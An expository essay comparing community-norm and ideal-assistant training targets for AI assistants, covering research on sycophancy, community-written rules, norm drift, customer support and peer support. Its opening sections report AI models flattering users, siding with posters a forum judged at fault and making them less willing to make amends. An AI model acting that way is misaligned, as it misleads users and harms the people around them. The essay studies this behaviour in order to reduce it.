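On r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict they were part of and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members answer "You're the Asshole" or "Not the Asshole", and the votes decide the verdict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Across the study's broader set of advice questions and harmful plans, models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

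In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that whether replies endorsed or disapproved of a person's behavior changed what that person wanted to do. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got endorsing replies rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who got disapproving ones. Participants in the experiments also wrote letters to the other person, and 75% of those who got disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got endorsing ones.

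Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the same source again. An assistant trained on such ratings would learn to take the user's side, which is the kind of problem OpenAI had with its GPT-4o update. Forum members who vote on a stranger's conflict have less reason to please that stranger.

The 51% figure has a weakness because the researchers chose only posts with a guilty verdict. The human rate is therefore 0% by construction, and a model that condemned everyone would get a perfect score. The live-chat experiment has a similar problem because nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some people may have become more apologetic than they should have been.

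The measure of siding with the user also needs careful interpretation. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that the released data include both open-ended replies and one-word verdicts, though they include only the verdicts for GPT-5, Qwen and DeepSeek. A model might answer "You're the Asshole" when asked for a verdict but still write a soothing reply when someone just tells their story.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) found such a gap in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*. They gave seven models 200 posts from the forum, once asking for comment on an unnamed narrator's behavior and once sending the post as if the user had written it. Models dropped their criticism for the user on 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of the posts where they had criticized the narrator. They rarely criticized the user when they had not criticized the narrator.

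This comparison doesn't depend on the forum being right, because it compares each model with itself. However, only the narrator version asked for an evaluation, so the lack of a request could explain some of the missing criticism. It is harder to explain in this way why telling the models that the user was lonely or distressed made most of them criticize even less.

Another test describes the same conflict from both sides. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four recent models 1,000 such pairs and asked for a one-word verdict on each narrator. In each pair, the forum had cleared one narrator and the other account gave the side of the party at fault, so clearing both was a mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both in 43% of pairs through its consumer app and 82.3% through its developer interface. In most of the study's other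 comparisons, however, the consumer apps were more sycophantic, so tests through developer interfaces may understate what ordinary users see.

The forum's verdicts still don't establish who was wrong, because members hear only one side and their norms are mostly American. Cheng and colleagues found similar results using crowdworkers' judgments, which makes it less likely that Reddit's peculiarities explain the gap. In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they add that they use human replies to measure how common sycophancy is, not to define how a model should behave.

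Imitating the community's replies may not stop a model from endorsing users too often, even if the community is the better judge. On general advice questions, people endorse the user in roughly half of the replies that take a clear stance. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, tried to bring the small model Qwen3-8B close to that rate. The unmodified model endorsed users 82.6% of the time, compared with 84.0% when the prompt included five human replies as examples. After training on preference pairs that favored replies with the same stance as a human reply to the same question, the model endorsed users 89.4% of the time. It had learned to rank its training pairs perfectly, so it may have memorized them without learning when people disapprove.

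The researchers' own method worked better. For each conflict, the model lists other people whom the advice could affect, drafts ten replies and predicts which replies each person would find unacceptable. Training then favors replies that nobody would reject. This lowered the endorsement rate to 48.9%. The researchers also trained models from four families on r/AmITheAsshole posts. On average, these models cleared 34.1% of the posters whom the forum had blamed, down from 75.0%. The trained Qwen3-8B also blamed more of the posters whom the forum had cleared.

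This method combines the two targets. The model learns when to criticize from a principle about considering everyone involved, much as it might from a written ideal, and it never trains on a forum member's reply. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used human replies to decide how much the model should criticize, adjusting the method's settings until the model's endorsement rate matched that of human replies on a separate set of questions.

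### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of the training target, researchers would train every version from the same model, with the same prompts, number of examples, amount of text and training settings. They would evaluate each version's first reply instead of having a judge choose among drafts. They would also keep an untuned copy as a control, because the counterspeech study suggests that tuning can make replies worse even with curated data.

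Community replies and assistant replies usually differ in both what they advise and how they sound, so a good experiment would vary these separately. For the tenant with the missing deposit, the four kinds of training reply might look like this:

| | Forum manner | Assistant manner |
|---|---|---|
| Forum advice | "Ha, good luck. Just file in small claims, they always fold." | "I recommend filing in small claims court. Landlords always settle once you do." |
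| Assistant advice | "Depends where you live, mate. Which state? Ask for an itemized list in the meantime." | "The deadline depends on your state. Where do you live? Meanwhile, you can request an itemized list of deductions." |

If both versions with the forum's advice did badly, the advice would be the problem, and if both versions in the forum's manner did badly, it would be the manner. However, the starting model may assign much lower probability to one manner than the other, and training on off-policy replies can itself do damage. The researchers should therefore report the starting loss on each set and, if possible, choose examples that make the losses similar.

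Outcome measures need as much care as the training data. A persuasion score would favor the confident claim that landlords always settle, even though it is false. It would be better to check the advice for accuracy, ask forum members and outsiders separately what they think of it, and find out a few months later whether the tenants got their deposits back. Researchers could do all of this with participants' consent, for example in private Reddit communities like those Oswald and colleagues set up.

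The experiment would also have to be larger than the one in Zurich. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. With the Zurich rates of 16.8% and 9.0%, that is about 290 per condition, compared with roughly 160 in the actual experiment. If the true difference were half as large, each condition would need about 1,000.

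## Should an assistant follow its users' norms or the standards of its role?

An experiment can show which kind of training helps more tenants recover their deposits, but someone has to decide first that recovering deposits is what matters. A developer could take the standard for a good reply from the assistant's users or from an idea of what assistants are for. Two invented communities show where this choice makes a difference.

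The first is an online support group for people trying to stop drinking. Its members value blunt talk. When someone writes, "I only had two beers, so it doesn't count", a typical reply is, "It counts. Stop lying to yourself and call someone tonight." The second is a health forum whose members believe that a juice fast cures bacterial infections. They treat anyone who admits to taking antibiotics as an outsider. When someone describes a cut with spreading redness and a fever, members usually recommend three days of juice.

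### The argument from the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers should train an assistant to meet the standards of its role. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Labelers who compare replies for a developer mostly judge them by criteria such as harmlessness.
2. Their choices are therefore evidence of how well the replies meet those criteria.
3. People's preferences are a poor target in themselves, because they change, conflict and are sometimes harmful.
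4. So the target should be the standards that suit the system's role. For a general-purpose assistant, this means the ideal of a good assistant.

The first step is a fair description of paid labeling, though not of upvotes or thumbs-up clicks. But describing current practice doesn't show that it is right. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, make the same observation and compare labelers to juries, who apply rules someone else gave them. They take this to show how much control the company has, since it writes the rules.

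If we treat labelers' choices as evidence, as in the second step, their accuracy matters more than their number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about labelers who don't notice antisemitic tropes. Suppose each labeler independently has a 30% chance of recognizing a coded antisemitic phrase. A majority of five labelers will catch it 16% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 2% of the time, so adding more such labelers makes the result worse. The researchers suggest choosing labelers directly affected by a harm, partly because they tend to know more about it.

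The support group illustrates the third step. A member may want a drink at ten in the evening and be glad the next morning that nobody encouraged it. Both preferences are real, and the assistant can't determine from the preferences alone which one to serve. One common answer is to serve the preferences people would have if they knew more and thought longer. That works for the person with the infected cut, who presumably wants to recover and is mistaken about how. It works less well when someone's values change, because the later values may be no better informed than the earlier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that the assistant needs a standard for helping people whose wishes are unsettled, for example by letting their values develop without manipulating them.

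The fourth step is a weaker objection to community norms than it may seem. Norms differ from preferences, since people regularly follow norms they would rather ignore, such as waiting in line. A role can also be specific to a community, such as "assistant to this support group", and the group may know best what that role requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves want different standards for different systems, negotiated among everyone with a stake in them. Their argument is strong against training on whatever people happen to like, but it doesn't settle how much of the standard a community should set.

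### People outside the conversation

An assistant's replies also affect people who never use it. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that an assistant has to answer to the claims of its user, its developer and society. They call it misaligned if it disproportionately favors one of these parties at another's expense.

On the health forum, an assistant that praised juice fasts to keep members subscribed would favor the developer over the user. One that helped members talk strangers out of taking antibiotics would favor the user over society. But an assistant that refused to discuss fasting with anyone, including people who fast for religious reasons, could restrict its users for very little public benefit.

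Most of the difficulty lies in the word "disproportionately", and Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that people need principles to decide what is proportionate. They want these principles to come from fair public deliberation and expect them to vary somewhat with local customs. So their framework rules out treating users as the only people who count, but it allows for a community's norms where they harm nobody else.

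They also find gaps in Askell and colleagues' standard of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In their summary, a harmless assistant avoids causing offense and adapts to different cultures and contexts. An assistant in the support group may not be able to do both, because members look after one another by saying things like "Stop lying to yourself," which might well offend someone.

### The argument from appropriateness

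Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, make the best-developed case for community norms. They start from the fact that people judge the same words differently in different settings. For example, a phone might have two apps that run on the same model, one for technical support and one for writing comedy. A crude joke would be inappropriate in the support app but suitable in the comedy app, and the user accepts an app's norms by choosing it.

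A developer who wants one standard for every setting has to avoid anything that might upset someone. Leibo and colleagues think this produces a "lowest common denominator" model, which sounds like a corporate helpline and satisfies nobody.

A single standard can also silence minorities. Leibo and colleagues cite research showing that both software and human moderators flag posts in African American English as offensive more often than other posts. Toxicity detectors also give high scores to posts by drag queens, who often use insults affectionately. Other research they cite found that people judge the toxicity of a post more accurately when they share the writer's social identity. Supporters of role standards can accept all of this. If they treat labelers' choices as evidence, they can recognize that members of a community often know best what its words mean.

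The last part of the argument is political. Leibo and colleagues believe that no amount of information or reflection would end people's disagreements about values. Under any single standard, some groups would therefore impose their values on others, who may turn away from the technology or from society. They would rather have one company supply a base model with fundamental safety and legal safeguards, and let communities adapt copies of it to their own norms.

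A group has the strongest claim to govern its own tools when those tools affect only its members. The support group's bluntness mostly affects people who chose to join. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree on this point, writing that when a system places little burden on others, people who disagree can each run their own version.

But members of a group also disagree with each other. Leibo and colleagues hope that people who dislike a community's norms will move to another one, though they admit that leaving may be too hard for someone whose friends are all there. They also expect most members to leave correcting the assistant to others, since they benefit whether or not they help. The assistant might then learn mainly from the most active few, as a model trained on Naver comments would.

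Some norms are also bad. Leibo and colleagues give the example of slavery, which societies once considered appropriate. A related paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), responds to the worry that this view makes all norms equally good. It compares society to a quilt, whose patches can have any pattern as long as the stitching is sound. Similarly, researchers can study how well a society learns, adapts and resolves conflicts, whatever its norms are.

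That answer is incomplete, because norms can help people live together even when what they tell one another is false. The health forum could be friendly, stable and good at settling arguments while its members die of treatable infections.

### Why following a norm differs from copying replies

The appropriateness argument gives communities authority over their assistants, but it doesn't support the community target. According to Leibo and colleagues, what is appropriate depends on who is speaking. You can make a critical joke about your own father and still be offended when a friend agrees too warmly. In the support group, members accept "Stop lying to yourself" from people who have had to say it to themselves. From an assistant that has never had a drink, it might sound like contempt, or members might want the assistant to be just as blunt as they are. Their replies to one another don't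 show which, because none came from an assistant.

So a developer who copies members' replies may break the group's norms. To follow those norms, the developer has to find out how members want an assistant to speak to them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, offer a useful way to divide up the question. They distinguish kinds of utterance by what makes each one succeed. Here are four of the five kinds, with examples that someone might post in the support group:

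| Kind of utterance | Example | What makes it good |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | "Two beers count as a relapse here." | It is true |
| Directive | "Call someone tonight." | It serves a goal the listener has reason to pursue |
| Expression of feeling | "I'm so proud of you." | The speaker really has the feeling |
| Commitment | "Message me at 3 a.m. and I'll answer." | The speaker keeps it |

The group can decide how bluntly to phrase any of these. It can also decide what counts as a relapse under its own rules, which makes the first example true. But it can't give the assistant feelings or make it keep a promise. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are wary of AI expressing feelings, though they would let a therapy program say "I'm sorry to hear that" if this helps the patient and the patient understands what the program is.

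"A juice fast cures infections" is a claim about the world, so the health forum's members can't make it true by agreeing on it. Context still matters somewhat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel exempt storytelling from most demands for accuracy, so an assistant could write a story in which juice saves the hero, but it shouldn't tell someone with a fever that a juice fast will cure them.

Leibo and colleagues might object that communities also have norms about what counts as a good reason, and that no account of the facts will seem neutral to everyone. This is surely right about persuasion, since people who distrust doctors won't change their minds because an assistant cites a medical journal. But what the forum accepts as a reason doesn't affect the course of an infection.

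A community can hold a false belief and still have useful habits. Leibo and colleagues describe how a group might avoid poisonous plants because it considers them sacred to the gods, a habit that would save lives even though the explanation is wrong. The health forum's members may likewise tell one another to rest and to check on anyone who is ill. An assistant could encourage this, learn the forum's vocabulary and never mock anyone. It should still tell the person with the infected cut that juice won't cure it and that spreading redness with a fever needs urgent medical care. If that person refuses treatment, the assistant can respect the decision without endorsing the belief behind it.

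Some members will stop using an honest assistant because it contradicts the belief that holds the forum together. Leibo and colleagues also cite experiments in which showing people opposing political views on social media had no effect or even hardened their opinions. If most members leave, the honest assistant will help only a few. But an assistant that agreed with the forum would keep its users by telling sick people to avoid the treatment they need.

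### What a group does and what it endorses

In both communities, what members do can differ from what they would endorse after thinking about it, and either can differ from the truth.

| | Support group | Health forum |
|---|---|---|
| What members do | Speak bluntly, and sometimes cruelly | Tell sick people to fast |
| What they would probably endorse on reflection | Bluntness that helps, but no cruelty | Fasting, but also keeping one another alive |
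| What is true | Bluntness may or may not help people stay sober | Fasting doesn't cure bacterial infections |

Reflection would probably improve the support group's norms, because members who lash out on a bad day are breaking their own standard. It would help the health forum less, since its members sincerely endorse the false belief. But they hold that belief because they want to get well, so an assistant can appeal to that aim.

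Learning from behavior alone captures only the first row. *Social Contract AI* (Fränken, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) tested a method for inferring a group's unwritten norms using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. GPT-4 played both the group's members, who had instructions such as "be selfish when making offers", and the assistant, which didn't know those instructions. The assistant started with a random policy and rewrote it after each of five rounds based on how everyone had played.

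The assistant soon learned to make the same offers as the group. When 80% of the members were selfish and 20% altruistic, it became selfish in about 80% of the runs and altruistic in the rest. This is the community target in miniature, and it shows the problem with copying behavior. People who make selfish offers may still think that everyone should share fairly, but the assistant would learn only the selfishness. (The simulated players had no opinions apart from their instructions, so the experiment couldn't test this.)

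The assistant's learning was also fragile. After learning to be selfish when dividing dollars, it had to divide grams of medicine, and its offers moved strongly toward an altruistic default that the researchers had chosen. The result was kinder in this case, but a norm inferred in one setting may not carry over to the next. In another test, the members were generous but rude, rather like the support group. The assistant learned their generosity more slowly and still didn't fully match it after five rounds.

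Agreement on reflection isn't always enough, even when no facts are in dispute. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that some societies consider it civil for people of low caste or rank to humble themselves before their superiors. Most people in such a society might sincerely endorse the custom, although it expresses the opposite of mutual respect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore think that developers should look to the values civility is supposed to serve, and that existing norms always need criticism.

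### Communities as authors of the standard

A community can also help write the standard for an assistant without writing any of its replies. In the best-known trial, Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They then trained a model on the rules that had broad support. Companies' written specifications work in much the same way, except that company staff choose the rules.

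That trial sampled a whole country, but a small community could use the same method. The support group might agree on rules such as "Be direct about excuses" and "Never mock anyone for a relapse". A model would draft replies that follow the rules, and members would check a sample of them. The model could then keep the group's bluntness without imitating its worst posts, and members who never post would have a say. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people find it easier to agree on general standards than on every detail of how a system behaves.

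How the group counts votes can change the result. Suppose it has 80 long-standing members and 20 newcomers, who vote on two versions of a rule:

| Rule | Long-standing members in favor | Newcomers in favor | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people plainly when they are making excuses | 90% | 25% | 77% |
| Ask first, then tell them plainly | 70% | 80% | 72% |

The first version gets more votes overall, but three-quarters of the newcomers oppose it, and a harsh reply might drive them away just when they most need help. The second has at least 70% support in both groups. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss several ways to give more weight to the people with the most at stake, such as letting whoever objects most strongly decide. None of these methods is neutral, so the group has to agree on one before it can settle the rules.

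Written rules also leave out some of what members know. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state, from implicit ones, which they recognize but can't put into words, such as how close to stand to someone. The line between bluntness and cruelty is probably implicit. To teach it, a developer could add examples that members have marked as acceptable or not, or use records of what moderators have removed. The developer would then be using members' posts as evidence of the standard rather than as replies to imitate.

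Letting the health forum's members write the rules doesn't solve its problem, because they could follow a fair procedure and still adopt the rule "Never recommend antibiotics". This is why Leibo and colleagues leave basic safeguards to the company that supplies the base model. But they don't think those safeguards can settle every case. If an extremist social network instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, they think whether the company should step in depends on the circumstances and the law, and they expect people to argue about such cases for a long time. The health forum's case seems easier, because following its rule could kill the person who asks.

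### When norms change

Norms can change quickly, as they did for smoking in public, and an assistant that learned the old ones may hold people back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this risk. In it, each user has values V, the user's personal assistant has a record M of those values, and E stands for the values that best fit current conditions. Leaving out social influence and random exploration, each step changes them as follows:

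M ← M + λ(V − M)

V ← V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

The assistant updates its record at rate λ. The user learns from the world at rate w, but the assistant also pulls the user back toward its record with strength α. Suppose conditions change by a steady amount v per step. Once V and M are moving at the same pace as E, the first equation requires V − M = v/λ. Putting this into the second gives

E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ).

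This is how far the user lags behind the world. With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, the lag is 0.1 if the assistant has no influence, and 0.3 if α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1. Halving λ, so that the record goes out of date more easily, raises the lag to 0.5.

In the model, people are also more likely to use an assistant whose record is close to their own values, regardless of how well either fits the world. Tomašev and colleagues call the result a trust trap. On the health forum, for example, members would trust an assistant that shared their belief about juice, and that trust would help the belief persist.

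The model is built on the assumption that assistants pull people toward their old values, so it isn't evidence that they do. It does show that faster updating reduces the lag if such a pull exists. In the model, some values also fit current conditions best, although Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting a social change can be a moral duty.

Updating norms too fast is also dangerous. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Some users coordinated to teach it abusive language, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Leibo and colleagues suggest letting an assistant learn a new norm right away but not act on it until it has passed tests. A community that writes its own rules could similarly review them every year and wait a few weeks before a change takes effect. The support group would also benefit from asking people who have left,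 since they may know best which of its rules no longer work.

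## When does each target suit the job?

A developer can narrow the choice with five questions about the job.

| Question | Favors the community target | Favors the ideal-assistant target |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model represent people or advise them? | Represent | Advise |
| Are members' mistakes scattered or shared? | Scattered | Shared |
| How much harm can one bad reply do? | Little | A lot |
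| Do users know they are talking to a machine? | Yes | No |
| Did members agree to this use of their words? | Yes | No |

The choice of target depends mostly on whether the model will represent people or advise them. A model that stands in for renters in a housing study should get the deposit deadline wrong about as often as renters do, while a model that advises a tenant should give the correct deadline.

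A developer can find out whether mistakes are scattered or shared by collecting members' answers to a few hundred questions with known answers. Suppose members are right 40% of the time on average. If their most common answer is right on 80% of the questions, most of their mistakes are scattered, and sampling at a low temperature will help. If the most common answer is right on only 30%, many mistakes are shared, and a low temperature will make the model worse than the average member.

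Suppose tenants value each harmless forum-style reply one point more than an assistant's reply. If 2% of the forum-style replies are harmful, the forum style is better overall only if those replies are, on average, less than 49 points worse than an assistant's. A useless joke about a landlord might be one or two points worse, but advice to treat an infected cut with juice could kill someone.

When a model says "Mine kept the lot", the statement is untrue even if users know they are talking to a machine. A tenant who thinks a person wrote it will also treat it as evidence from personal experience, as readers of the undisclosed AI accounts in the Zurich experiment may have done.

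Consent depends on how people's words are used as well as on the words themselves. People who post on a public forum expect strangers to read their posts, but they haven't necessarily agreed to have them used to train a product. The chatbot Lee Luda was trained on chats whose writers hadn't even expected strangers to read them.

### Simulating a population

Imitating the user community is the suitable target when researchers want to know how renters would react to a new leaflet or how forum members would react to a rule change. The model then has to reproduce the group's mistakes, rudeness and disagreements.

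Sounding like a community is a poor test of whether a model can identify what that community prefers. In Lin and Wei's benchmark, three judge models rated DeepSeek-R1's community-style comments the most convincing among those from 17 models. But DeepSeek-R1 identified a community's favorite comment only 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. DeepSeek-V3 was the best at identifying the favorite, but it wrote much less convincing comments.

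Another task asked models to predict how a community's support would divide among several comments. DeepSeek-R1's predicted shares were the closest to the real ones, yet it put the comments in almost random order. One possible reason is that nearly equal shares are a safe guess. Suppose the real shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A prediction of 25% for each has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.028. A prediction of 70%, 20%, 7% and 3% has the order right but a divergence of 0.052, which counts as worse. Researchers who simulate a population should therefore check the order as well as the divergence. (Here even the "real" shares were estimates, because Reddit publishes only net scores.)

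Models also did better when Lin and Wei gave them a community's raw conversations instead of a summary. A summary of the renters' forum might mention that members distrust landlords but leave out how many recommend small claims court.

### Customer support

Developers train customer support tools on replies from a company's support agents, because customers' own messages make poor replies to other customers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied such a tool at a large company that sells business software. The tool's developer fine-tuned GPT-3 on past chats labeled with their outcomes, such as whether the agent had solved the problem, and gave extra weight to chats by top-performing agents.

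Extra weight changes the proportions the model learns. If top agents wrote 20% of the replies and each of theirs counts three times in the loss, their share of the total weight rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or 43%. The best members of a forum have influence only if they post a lot, but here the developer could choose whom to copy. The developer then trained the model to prefer replies that showed empathy, offered suitable documentation and avoided unprofessional language. This made the target closer to an ideal assistant, even though the data came from ordinary work. Human agents saw the suggestions and could edit or ignore them.

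With the tool, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The increase was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. The tool had little effect on the productivity of the most skilled agents, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Agents with two months of experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months who didn't. Agents also seem to have learned from the tool, because during outages they were still more productive than they had been before they started using it.

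Managers decided who got the tool first, so the comparison wasn't randomized. Alibaba later ran a randomized experiment with 5,940 first-year agents on its shopping platform Taobao. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the effects of giving agents a tool that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. They divided the agents into fifths by earlier customer ratings.

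| Agents' earlier ratings | Time to identify the problem | Customer rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.4% | +0.81 |
| Second | −10.4% | +0.19 |
| Third | −10.9% | +0.08 |
| Fourth | −7.1% | No significant change |
| Highest fifth | −3.9% | −0.28 |

The best agents used the suggestions in 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the weakest. Ni and colleagues found that the best agents spent more time in other chats when they used the tool, which left customers waiting. More of those customers also came back with the same problem.

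The estimated effects for the lowest- and highest-rated agents may be too large. Some agents land in the lowest fifth because of a bad month and would probably have improved without the tool. Comparing them with equally low-rated agents who lacked the tool should remove this effect. But the average rating of the lowest fifth rose by 0.80 points after they got the tool, almost exactly the estimated benefit, so the estimate includes almost no correction for natural recovery. Similarly, the best agents' ratings could have fallen partly because a lucky month ended.

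Across all agents, the tool didn't change how often customers returned with the same problem. Ni and colleagues point out that the company's rules on what agents may offer stayed the same. A model that learns how the best agents explain a refund policy still can't make the policy more generous.

Copying the best agents could also become harder over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that top agents increasingly followed the model's suggestions, even though this made their conversations slightly worse. If this continues, their chats will contain less for the next version to learn. A developer could exempt some top agents from the tool to protect the quality of their work and keep a supply of original replies.

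### Languages with little data

For many languages, developers can't find enough forum replies or enough paid demonstrations. The Aya project asked speakers to write examples. *Aya Model* (2024) describes the resulting collection, which Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) present in *Aya Dataset*. Over about a year, 2,997 people from 110 countries produced roughly 204,000 pairs of prompts and replies in 65 languages, some from scratch and some by correcting existing data.

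That averages about 68 pairs per person and 3,100 per language, though the real numbers surely vary a lot. A few thousand pairs could be enough to teach an assistant's way of answering, as LIMA's 1,000 were, but they can't cover much local knowledge. A developer needs more pretraining text in the language for that.

The contributors belong to the communities that the model will serve, but they wrote replies to requests instead of talking to one another, so the project follows the ideal-assistant target with local contributors. This meets several of the tests, since speakers can decide what counts as polite in their own language and know from the start how their writing will be used. It still matters who volunteers. OpenAssistant's contributors, for example, were mostly young and male.

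### Peer support

In a peer-support group, people with the same illness, addiction or loss help one another. Much of what they offer can't come from a machine, though imitating them is appealing because an assistant's usual manner can seem cold.

*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) summarizes research on such groups. Members value shared experience, trust and recognition. Some provide information, some comfort people, some welcome newcomers and some tell their own stories. A model could provide information and perhaps help comfort people and welcome newcomers, but it has no story of its own to tell. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Goel and others on peer-like support for caregivers, which found that models can use first-person language that falsely implies lived experience.

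A group may also share dangerous norms, like the Twitter community that promoted eating disorders, and a bad reply can seriously harm someone in distress. Peers' messages are often private or painful, which makes consent to use them harder to get. Nearly every test therefore favors the ideal-assistant target for peer support, even though the community's own manner matters more here than in most jobs.

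For the group of people trying to stop drinking, the model could reasonably follow rules that members have written. When someone wants to hear from people who have been through the same thing, the model could direct them to a member who is awake, or to other members' posts if those members have agreed to share them this way. Before relying on the model, the group should test whether people who use it still talk to one another and whether they drink less.

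### General advice

A general assistant answers people from thousands of communities, often on subjects where mistakes cause harm. The ideal-assistant target suits this job because it produces a model that can ask for missing facts, admit ignorance and be right when most people are wrong.

Training toward an idealized assistant reduces variety and gives a small number of people a lot of influence over what counts as good advice. The resulting assistants may also ignore what ordinary people know from experience. Goyal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 1,000 questions based on Reddit posts and let them search the web. GPT-4o-mini searched for 3.6% of the questions and GPT-5 for 20%. In a second run, the models had to search every time. Over both runs, only 18 of their 4,932 citations pointed to Reddit, while government and medical sites were much more common. Those sites are the right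 sources for a tax rule, but no government site can answer one of the audit's questions, which asked how long people's longest flare-up of health anxiety had lasted.

An assistant doesn't have to sound stiff. On a formality scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's answers averaged 0.54, the Reddit comments 0.65 and GPT-4o-mini's answers 0.90.

Assistants may also weaken the communities they learned from. Wang, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Instead of Replacing Online Coding Communities with AI*, cite research showing that the programming site Stack Overflow lost about a million daily visitors after ChatGPT's release. If fewer people ask and answer questions there, later models will have less recent human advice to learn from.

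### Community questions with assistant-written answers

Several designs combine the targets. The simplest takes its prompts from people and its replies from an assistant model, as Reflection AI did for part of Beam's training data. The trained model learns to handle vague and misspelled requests without learning how other people would answer them.

Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested this with LMSYS chatbot conversations. They removed toxic and duplicate conversations, kept the first message from each of the 453,889 that remained, and had Llama 3.1 405B write new replies. They then fine-tuned smaller models on these messages and replies, and GPT-4 graded the models from 1 to 10 on 80 test conversations.

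A small Llama model scored 6.82 after this training. It scored 4.15 when trained instead on the best of the replies that chatbots had originally given to the same messages. Those chatbots were older, so much of the gain came from using a better author for the replies.

The human prompts also helped. Trained on 49,052 examples with replies written by Llama 3.1 405B, the small model scored 6.20 with human prompts and 5.61 with model-written prompts. The researchers had picked the highest-rated of their 453,000 examples for this comparison, which may explain part of the lead. In the main experiment, three of four small models did better with the human prompts than with the strongest synthetic data set, and the fourth did slightly worse.

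Training on human-written prompts doesn't guarantee that a model learns local knowledge. Ma and colleagues also translated the prompts into Japanese and had the same models write replies. Models trained on this data followed Japanese instructions well but were weak on questions about Japanese culture. The people who wrote the prompts mostly wrote in English, so they presumably seldom asked about life in Japan. Speakers of a language who write their own examples, as in Aya, can at least include questions about local life.

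All of these prompts came from people who were already talking to a chatbot. Forum posts are longer and often assume readers know the forum. Goyal and colleagues used a model to condense Reddit posts (median length 162 words) into short standalone questions. They checked 60 by hand and found no changes in meaning. A developer could do the same for a renters' forum but should keep some of the original posts, because tenants will also write long and confusing messages.

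A developer who wants to keep community members' replies as the training target can have a model lightly rewrite them. In OpenAI's experiments with human data, this kind of rewriting made the trained models less incoherent.

### A community's style with checked content

A model can also learn what to say from reliable sources and how to say it from a community. For the renters' forum, a housing lawyer could approve a short answer about deposits. A model would then reword it in the forum's style: "Depends on your state, mate. Here in ours it's 30 days." Training on these reworded answers teaches the forum's tone without its members' mistakes.

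Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, tried something similar with a general conversational tone. A Google model wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, then reworded each answer to sound like speech without changing its meaning. The researchers kept a reworded answer only if it scored at least 75 for reading ease:

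206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

Short words and short sentences raise the score. If an answer fell short, the model got up to three attempts to simplify it.

Under most training settings, fine-tuning a small Llama model on only 100 of these examples was enough for more than 90% of its replies to score at least 60. The same model did much worse when the researchers only instructed it to sound conversational. The fine-tuned model's replies also stayed close in meaning to the expected ones, by an automatic measure.

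This is encouraging, but the measures miss a lot. "They have ten days" and "They have five days" both score 118.2 for reading ease, and an automatic comparison of meaning might rate them as nearly the same. The reading-ease score also misses the jokes, shared references and sense of when to be blunt that are part of a community's tone. Marquardt and Brule work for a company that builds such systems, and they tested one simple style. Anyone who applies the method to a forum should have an expert compare each reworded answer with the original, and should ask members whether it sounds right.

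### Retrieving members' posts

For each question, a *retrieval* system searches a collection of documents and places the most relevant ones in the model's prompt. Like an instruction, retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer can remove a member's post by deleting it from the collection. The answer can also name the member and link to the post, which fine-tuning doesn't allow.

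Reddit Answers searches Reddit and writes a single answer that quotes members and links to their comments. Goyal and colleagues audited it with 10,000 questions from 20 communities about money, health, law and family life. They asked each question three times and collected 14.7 million comments from the threads the tool found.

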